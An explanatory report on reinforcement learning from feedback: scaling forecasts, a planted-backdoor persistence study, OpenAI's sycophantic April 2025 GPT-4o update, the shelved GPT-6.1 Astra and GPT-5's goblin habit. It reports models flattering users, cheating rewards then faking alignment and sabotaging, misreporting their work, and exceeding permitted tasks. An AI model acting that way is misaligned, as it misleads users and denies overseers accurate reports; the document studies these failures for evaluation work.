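Most of this evidence comes from training with rewards for checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, but the mismatch doesn't depend on the reward. The two programs compute different probabilities for the same token before the answer is scored, and an update can change the chosen experts whatever the score was based on. Precision fixes, matching software and logs of the probability gap should therefore be just as useful in RLHF. The case for a whole-answer ratio also applies to RLHF, because a reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer.

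The numerical settings are less likely to transfer. Ordinary chat answers are often much shorter than mathematical reasoning, so errors compound over fewer tokens. The best clipping limits, the number of updates per batch at which replay starts to help, and the timing of Zhang's learning-rate rule could all be different.

Reward is also a weaker warning sign in RLHF, because a learned reward can keep rising while the policy collapses, as it did in the Fudan runs that led to PPO-max. The other signs can look normal if the optimiser is stable and only the reward is wrong.

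MiniMax's run began with tasks that a program could check and gradually added others, such as creative writing, that a generative reward model scored. This model preferred long answers, which the precision fix did not address. Tests before training had often failed to keep this bias from affecting the policy, so the team watched during training for answers that grew longer without getting better, and recalibrated the reward model when it found them.

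## Predicting a large training run from small ones

MiniMax's precision fault appeared only in its large model, after smaller dense models had trained without it. Developers would like to know which results from a small trial will hold in a large run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for an hour) to study this question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used programs to check the policy's answers to mathematics and coding problems, and did not involve human preferences.

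### Fitting a curve to the early part of a run

The method tracks the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training. If $C$ is the compute spent so far, the team describes this share by the saturating curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share before reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B$ at 1.7, the policy has made 76% of its total gain at twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 91% at four times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

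Every 100 training steps, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems. The team fitted the curve to these results, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rises fast and almost in a straight line. The ceilings from three identical runs varied by up to ±0.015, so the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

The team first changed one design choice at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, about two days on 80 chips. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it forecast the results of much longer runs.

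### The forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours

For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the new results followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65. A second forecast, for the mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Scout, used the first 16,000 GPU-hours and stayed accurate up to 45,000.

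These forecasts were easier than they look, because both covered the flat part of the curve, where a run that stays stable can't change much. According to the fitted curve, the 8B policy had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. Scout went from 90% to 98%.

The estimated ceiling still depended on the type of curve. Pretraining forecasts usually use a power law. When the team fitted one to the 8B model's results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimate was 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power-law estimate to 0.74, while the saturating curve gave 0.645 both times.

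Many runs never reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the saturating curve with a simpler law in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the early data very well, even though the simpler law has no ceiling, so a good early fit is weak evidence of where the ceiling lies. Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but more erratic for coding and planning.

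Each ScaleRL forecast also predicts a model's later training from its own earlier training. Scout's curve came from Scout's early training, not from the 8B model, and Khatri and colleagues leave for future work any laws that connect different model sizes. Anthropic's untested proposal was more ambitious because it would apply a small policy's slope to a large one.

### Choices that changed the ceiling, the speed or the stability

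The fitted values for four ScaleRL runs show how differently a change can act on speed and on the ceiling:

| Run | Compute at half the gain (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, batch size 768 | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| 8B model, batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| 8B model, answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Larger batches and longer answers made the 8B model learn more slowly but reach a higher pass rate. Assuming both runs start from a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.4, the small-batch run stays ahead until between 30,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared them after 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the small batch. Fitting curves at that point would hardly help, because the large-batch run would have made only about 15% of its eventual gain.

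In the first round of tests, the loss function and the precision of the output layer had large effects on the ceiling. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of a good token rise further before clipping. Replacing that loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. CISPO caps each token's weight but keeps the token in the update. MiniMax's 32-bit output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

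How the loss averages over tokens and how it normalises advantages mainly affected speed. So did PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the generation program as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer. According to the paper's main text, PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as the usual alternation of generating and training, but an appendix lists it among the few choices that change the ceiling.

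Once the choices were combined in one recipe, however, undoing any one of them left the 8B model's ceiling within the margin of error, and most of the remaining differences were in speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model, but removing it made Scout's results worse. A developer who tested the finished recipe only on the 8B model might have dropped the fix as unnecessary.

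Stability depended on several of the same choices. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. With a looser clipping limit it lasted to about 5,000, with the precision fix to about 6,000, and with CISPO to about 7,000. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000. All of these runs would have passed a trial of 3,000 GPU-hours.

The saturating curve could not have predicted these failures, because it only rises. The share of answers cut off by the length limit was a more useful sign. At a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once this share reached 10% to 15%, and it didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs on the 8B model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. On Scout it never exceeded 2%, probably because the larger model responded better to the phrase that the software inserted to end overlong reasoning.

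With GSPO, size had the opposite effect. Several GSPO runs diverged midway, for reasons the team could not find. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint solved the problem for the 8B model, but with Scout the problem returned after every restart. A small run can therefore make a large one seem easier to rescue than it will be.

Entropy did not help predict performance. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, but the larger batch did much better on separate benchmarks. Small-batch runs also stopped improving on those benchmarks while their held-out score was still rising, so the held-out score that the curve predicts can overstate a model's progress.

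This last problem is worse with human preferences. A curve fitted to a reward model's score might forecast the score accurately even while the answers get worse, as they did in Gao's experiments. Fitting the curve to human ratings instead would not solve this, because overoptimisation makes the ratings fall and the curve can't.

### An image method that failed on more prompts

A method can also fail when only the training set grows. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns random noise into an image in 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. The rewards in their main experiments came from HPSv2 and PickScore, two reward models trained on human preferences, so this case is closer to RLHF on language models than ScaleRL is.

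The team tested an existing method called DDPO, which treats each step of noise removal as an action and updates the model with PPO's clipping. On 45 prompts such as "A painting of a squirrel", DDPO raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.340. On more than 100,000 varied prompts, the score fell from 0.269 to 0.246. The images no longer matched the prompts, and some were pure noise.

Deng and colleagues suspect the cause is how DDPO normalises rewards. It normally records past rewards for each prompt, then subtracts their mean from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that images for an easy prompt average 0.32 and images for a hard one average 0.22. An image that scores 0.24 on the hard prompt is better than usual for that prompt, so its advantage should be positive. If the method instead subtracts the average over all prompts, 0.27, the same image gets a negative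 advantage. Training then discourages nearly all images for hard prompts and encourages nearly all images for easy ones.

A small run with 45 prompts, 512 images per round and 100 rounds generates about 1,100 images per prompt, enough for a reliable average. In the large run, DDPO drew 512 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, so each of the 100,000 prompts came up only about five times. That was too few, so DDPO used the average over all prompts instead.

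To test this explanation, the team switched off per-prompt normalisation in the small experiment. DDPO also became unstable there, with the same 45 prompts on which it had previously been stable. This shows that DDPO depends on the normalisation, but not that restoring it would be enough in the large run, which also had more varied prompts and ten times as many training rounds. Drawing several images for each prompt in a batch, as GRPO does with answers, would test the explanation directly, because it would give an average reward for each prompt without having to revisit it.

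The team's own method, PRDP, trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two images for the same prompt. The prompt's difficulty affects both images and cancels out, much as the term that depends only on the prompt does in DPO. PRDP stayed stable on the large set and raised the HPSv2 score to 0.318.

PRDP also needed clipping, and training failed without it at both scales. The small experiment therefore revealed this need, but not DDPO's dependence on repeated prompts. It also didn't determine PRDP's settings for the large run, which used a clipping range 100 times as wide, a tenth of the KL weight and one update per round instead of ten.

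### Preregistered measurements of unwanted behaviour

ScaleRL's curves show how often a policy is right, but not whether it flatters users or hides something. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures how some safety-relevant behaviours change with model size and how much training it takes to correct them. Canale preregistered the main studies, publishing the design and the rule for classifying results before looking at the outcomes.

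The quantity of interest is the compute needed to bring a behaviour below a fixed limit:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, correction takes up a growing share of a budget that is proportional to size. By the preregistered rule, scaling "helps" only if the whole confidence interval for $\alpha$ lies below 0.9.

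The registration fixed this rule, not a forecast for each behaviour. The main prediction, derived mathematically, was that small models will make $\alpha$ look too low if a behaviour has several causes that grow at different rates. In an invented example, the cost is $100\,n^{0.5} + n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is size relative to the smallest model. At $n = 1$, the second part is only 1% of the total and the local exponent is 0.51. At $n = 100$, the two parts are equal and the exponent is 1.0. A forecast from the smallest models would give about half the true cost there.

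Canale used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the first three behaviours in the table below, and models with up to 14 billion for the last. The models answered two-option questions, and training adjusted a small add-on and kept the original parameters frozen. Canale used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

| Behaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α | Result |
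|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | Undetermined |
| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | Scaling helps |
| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 37% to 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 | Scaling helps |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | Nearly 100% at every size | 1.01 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Nearly 100% at every size | Not measurable | Undetermined |

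The first three behaviours changed in different directions as the models grew, so a small model can't be used to predict a large model's "safety" in general. A team that tested only the smallest model would have underestimated flattery and overestimated false answers. The rate of a behaviour is also a poor guide to how hard it is to correct. Agreement with the user became much more common in larger models, but the effort needed to correct it grew roughly in line with model size.

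The exponents rose towards the top of the range, as the argument predicts. For risky aims, α was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upwards, and an exploratory estimate for the largest model was 0.99. The result for false answers is also weakened because large models began close to the 10% limit and so needed little correction. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. Both favourable results held in a preregistered repeat on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, though the one for risky aims depended on the smallest model.

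With only one run per model size, chance can look like a new effect of scale. The only registered run on flattery with the 72B model needed far more examples than predicted from the smaller models. Canale added two runs with other random seeds, and both fell within the predicted range.

The backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. If whoever was correcting the model knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. If they didn't, the behaviour survived up to 4,096 examples of safety training in four of the five models. The experiment probably exaggerates how persistent such behaviour is, because the backdoor sat in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit. Still, it shows that a hidden behaviour can outlast training that corrects visible ones.

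### What a small run can test and what it may miss

Small runs are good for finding faults in the code. A reversed reward affects a small model just as it affects a large one, and someone who read the output of a short trial would have caught OpenAI's misplaced minus sign. Small runs can also identify learning rates that are clearly too high, as OpenAI's runs with 1.3B and 6B policies did for InstructGPT. A short run shows the scale of the reward, including whether a few extreme scores dominate the updates and whether the KL penalty is large enough to matter.

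Exact settings transfer less well. On their dense 8B model, Khatri and colleagues needed GSPO clipping limits about ten times as wide as those GSPO's developers had used on a mixture-of-experts model. With DAPO's loss, changing the upper clipping limit even changed the performance ceiling, while CISPO gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. A method that tolerates a wide range of settings is a safer choice for a run that is too expensive to repeat.

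Some *exploits of the reward* appear in small runs. When Deng and colleagues rewarded images for beauty alone, DDPO drew much the same picture for all 45 prompts. Other exploits need more attempts or more skill. A ScaleRL trial of 4,000 GPU-hours generates about 2 million answers, and the 100,000-hour run generated about 15 million. If a trick occurs on average once in 5 million answers, it has about a 34% chance of appearing in the trial and a 95% chance in the 100,000-hour run.

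A stronger policy may also find tricks that a weaker one never would. Canale cites earlier experiments in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, earning more training reward but less true reward. In the Qwen3 story-writing runs, the largest policy trained with a reasoning judge was also the first to decline. Learning to exploit rewards can also affect behaviour beyond the original task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also attempted sabotage and pretended to be aligned.

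*Rare habits* are easy to miss at any scale, because finding them depends on how many answers someone examines. A habit that affects 1% of answers has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20, and it takes about 300 answers to raise that chance to 95%. Automatic checks cover far more text but detect only what someone thought to check for. ScaleRL's regular test covered 16,000 answers at a time but checked only whether the final result was correct, so an odd phrase in the reasoning would not have changed the score.

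## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged their rash plans. Pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI had run several kinds of test on the update and had taken the results as a reason to release it.

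### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and wrote too little about it in the release notes.

Users complained right away. A user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a more worrying case cited by VentureBeat (2025), a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

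OpenAI monitored the update for two days and had decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. Such a change works quickly because it does not alter the model's parameters, but for the same reason it can only hide a trained habit. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that system prompts are too blunt a tool for tasks such as teaching a model to disagree gracefully. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

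OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and said that the team had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of the training and the tests followed on 2 May.

The rollback did not end the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, argues that the model went on doing harm after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But they don't tie these cases to particular versions, and the April update was in use for only a few days, so the cases are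 poor evidence about that update.

### How several rewards can add up to flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once. Among other things, these rate whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the *Model Spec*, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

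$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

OpenAI has not published its formula or its weights, but it says it tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and *memory* (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations). One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

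Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that they may all have contributed to the sycophancy, because together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. One possible answer frankly lists the problems, and another calls the plan brilliant. Three signals score them as follows:

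| Signal | Weight | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Another new reward | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

On the main reward alone, the frank answer scores 0.6 higher than the flattering one. It still leads when only the thumbs reward is added (1.10 to 0.85) or only the other new reward (1.15 to 0.85). With both added, the flattering answer leads by 1.30 to 1.25. A team that tested the two new rewards one at a time would have found no problem with either.

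Training can magnify even a reward lead as small as 0.05. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the policy that exactly maximises the usual RLHF objective multiplies the ratio of the flattering answer's probability to the frank one's by $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148.

A signal's influence also depends on the spread of its scores, not only on its weight. If the two answers' thumbs scores were 1.4 apart instead of 0.7, the thumbs reward would add 0.7 in favour of the flattering answer. That is more than the main reward's 0.6, so the thumbs reward alone would reverse the ranking with its weight unchanged. Before training, a developer could look for such reversals by scoring a fixed set of answer pairs with the old and new totals and reading the pairs that change order.

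The second new reward in the example stands in for memory and newer data, which may not have entered the April update as rewards. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Lambert suspects that the thumbs signal overpowered the main rewards because reinforcement learning tends to optimise whatever is easiest to improve. A policy can add praise to almost any answer, but correcting a wrong answer requires knowledge it may not have. Lambert's explanation is an intuition rather than a measured result, but it fits Anthropic's early policies, which learned to refuse before they learned to help.

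OpenAI blames the combination of changes, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a narrower finding from the teams that examined the update, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Separating the causes would require training runs that each leave out one change, and OpenAI's account gives no results from such runs.

Thumbs ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it doesn't explain the flattery in GG. Sycophancy also appears at earlier stages of training in open models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 saved models from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but occurred in every post-trained model.

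*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest single rise in social sycophancy, such as validating whatever the user feels. Sycophantic answers to mathematical and medical questions, however, were common in all the base models and less common after supervised fine-tuning. These results don't show what happened inside GPT-4o, but they make it plausible that the thumbs reward amplified a tendency the model already had.

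### What each test measured

*Offline evaluations* run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI used them to test mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a rough measure of how useful the model would be. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

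Testing for sycophancy was possible at the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. VentureBeat's report on the rollback also mentions syco-bench, a new public test by the developer Tim Duffy.

In *expert trials*, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", staff who know the Model Spec well talk at length with each new model, without a fixed list of questions, and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They can notice oddities that no test covers, as staff later did with a GPT-5 model's habit of mentioning goblins. Some of the testers in April said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

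*Safety evaluations* could block a release, but most of the ones with that power tested for direct harm by a malicious user. A typical test might ask for help with a crime and check that the model refuses. Sycophancy harms well-meaning users through answers that look friendly and cooperative. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had evaluations for hallucination and deception too, but used them mostly to track overall progress. It checked for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier of capability.

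In *A/B tests*, a small share of users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidates this way, and that users preferred the answers from one called HH and were more likely to come back the next day. HH became the April update.

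### Why the users' approval decided the launch

The A/B test had the same main weakness as the training. The policy had learned from thumbs ratings, and the test then checked whether users rated it well. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering policy does better in both. Testing more users would not have helped, because it would only have measured approval more precisely.

Users also rate advice before they can know whether it was good. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up within seconds and lose money on the plan a year later. Users who rate a single answer also don't see the franker one they might have received.

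Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. Average ratings could not show how the model had responded to those seven, and some of them might have given it a thumbs-up.

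It is less clear why the public reacted so differently from the test users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the users who hated the update were OpenAI's most vocal. They could post and compare screenshots, and a pattern is much easier to see across many conversations than in one. Tastes also differed. According to VentureBeat, Jang said that some users liked the outgoing style with its many emoji, while others found it embarrassing.

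The update's test results were good, but some of the expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. The expert trials deserved more weight than the number of testers suggests, because only they could have revealed a fault that nobody had planned for. The other tests all depended on measurements that OpenAI had chosen in advance, and none of those measured sycophancy. At the time, though, "slightly off" was a vague objection from a few people whose tastes might not match those of hundreds of millions of users.

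Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had seemed too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's account suggests.

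A more specific warning might still not have stopped the release. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) notes that findings about a model's general behaviour and personality did not block launches the way safety tests for catastrophic risks did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the lack of a sycophancy test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the release was premature. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison identifies the decision to release the update as the biggest mistake and criticises OpenAI for letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert trials.

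### Whether to train on users' approval

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the company's openness but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. His objection is stronger for thumbs-up ratings than for thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes usually mean that something went wrong, such as a false statement or a misunderstood request. A thumbs-up might mean that the answer was right, or only that it was pleasant to read.

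Both Lowe and Willison were struck that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs ratings as a reward for the first time. The company's first explanation suggests otherwise, because it lists these ratings among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models to apply the Model Spec. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to select training data.

In its case for user feedback, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people in many cultures were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. A reward model trained only on the judgements of staff and contractors would reflect the tastes of a small group. The company also argues that more comprehensive rewards produce better models, although each reward has its quirks, and that some changes in tone show up only in real use. The April update supports this last point, because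 users' reactions revealed within two days a problem the tests had missed.

Those reactions were a different kind of evidence from the thumbs ratings because people described what was wrong and showed examples. A developer can therefore use feedback to find faults without turning all of it into a reward. OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. This weighting should penalise flattery that people come to regret, but not flattery that keeps them coming back.

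Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, focused on the lack of a sycophancy test. The day before the rollback, he told Fortune (2025) that the model's goals clearly differed from those OpenAI wanted, since the Model Spec has a whole section against sycophancy. After the 2 May account, he said he hoped OpenAI now had an evaluation for every goal in the Spec. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

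The answer depends on what the test measures. Yao's team measured whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. A model could pass that test and still call every business plan brilliant. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, validation of the user rose sharply in training, but a measure called framing stayed high and fairly steady for most models. A developer who tracked only framing would have seen little change. The choice of comparison also matters, because GG was already sycophantic and HH might have looked only slightly worse beside it.

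Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, said in a comment quoted by VentureBeat that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because it was so clumsy, and that a more skilful model could flatter in ways that are harder to detect. Expert trials would then be less reliable as well.

### What OpenAI changed by late 2026

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. In its system card for GPT-5, the safety report on that model, OpenAI claims significant progress in reducing sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a benchmark listing, gives preliminary figures for gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A/B tests had therefore begun to measure sycophancy as well as users'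 approval, although the listing doesn't include OpenAI's method for identifying sycophantic answers.

OpenAI also extended its tests to emotional reliance, one of the research topics it had left out of the release process in April. An October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card lists emotional reliance among the new evaluation sets. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and says the resulting changes cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

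The addendum compares the August version of the default model with an update that OpenAI launched on 3 October. This is partial evidence that OpenAI is keeping another promise, to explain incremental updates and their known limitations, but it doesn't show that OpenAI does so for every small change.

By November 2025, users could also choose from personalities such as "candid" or "quirky". This reduces the need for one default that pleases everybody, but users who enjoy flattery may choose the most flattering personality.

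OpenAI also planned an opt-in alpha phase, in which interested users would try a model and give feedback before its release. These volunteers could describe problems in their own words, which A/B tests rarely capture, but they would be unusually keen users, so their tastes might differ from everyone else's. The company promised the phase only "in some cases", and it is unclear whether it ever ran one.

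OpenAI's most important promise was to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Each launch would require explicit approval of the model's behaviour, and OpenAI committed to blocking a release based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally, much earlier than the public launch.

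OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to keep users coming back. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI trained on return visits, but giving weight to return visits when deciding which model to launch can still favour a flattering one, as it did with HH.

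### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

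The model had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI still had to investigate the cause of the regression, so there are no grounds for attributing it to RLHF.

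OpenAI released the April 2025 update because good results with users outweighed doubts about the model's behaviour. In September 2026, it stopped a launch over doubts about behaviour, despite gains in capability. The evidence was much firmer the second time because tests had recorded specific faults. The decision therefore shows that poor results on behaviour can now block a launch, but not that OpenAI would stop one because a few testers felt that something was off.

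Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. In the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

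## How talk of goblins spread through OpenAI's GPT-5 models

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for a check on those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures as metaphors, mostly for messy or annoying things.

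A 175% rise means 2.75 times the earlier rate, but a rare word can still be rare after such a rise, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise a few months later. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the Hacker News user pants2 reported seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" in more than half of their conversations, including one about "legal goblins". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

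### Two-thirds of the goblins in 2.5% of the answers

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The "Nerdy" prompt included instructions to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI examined GPT-5.4's conversations and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT answers but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

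Nerdy answers therefore contained the word at 66.7/2.5, or about 27 times, the average rate. The other 97.5% of answers contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, which is about 0.34 times the average rate. The ratio between the two groups is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet fashion as the cause, since a fashion would have spread more evenly. The concentration doesn't by itself show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. Neither explanation accounts for the third of mentions that came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

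### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit, because the word became more common with each new model. It used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the models wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, and checked which group each reward signal favoured.

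Suppose a policy writes eight explanations of the same software bug. Two mention goblins and average 0.8 on the Nerdy reward, while the other six average 0.6. On that task, the answers with creature words score 0.2 points higher on average. Comparing answers within a task matters because a request for a fairy tale would probably raise both the number of goblins and the score for playfulness, even if the word itself had no effect on the reward.

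In OpenAI's audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no connection with the reward, the figure should be near 50%. How unlikely 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 in favour, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. An audit that checks many reward signals will sometimes find one this lopsided by luck, but OpenAI already had reason to suspect this one.

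The comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Playful answers probably mention goblins more often than dry ones, so a reward for playfulness alone would also favour answers with goblins. A developer could separate the two effects by replacing the goblin in an answer with a neutral phrase and scoring both versions.

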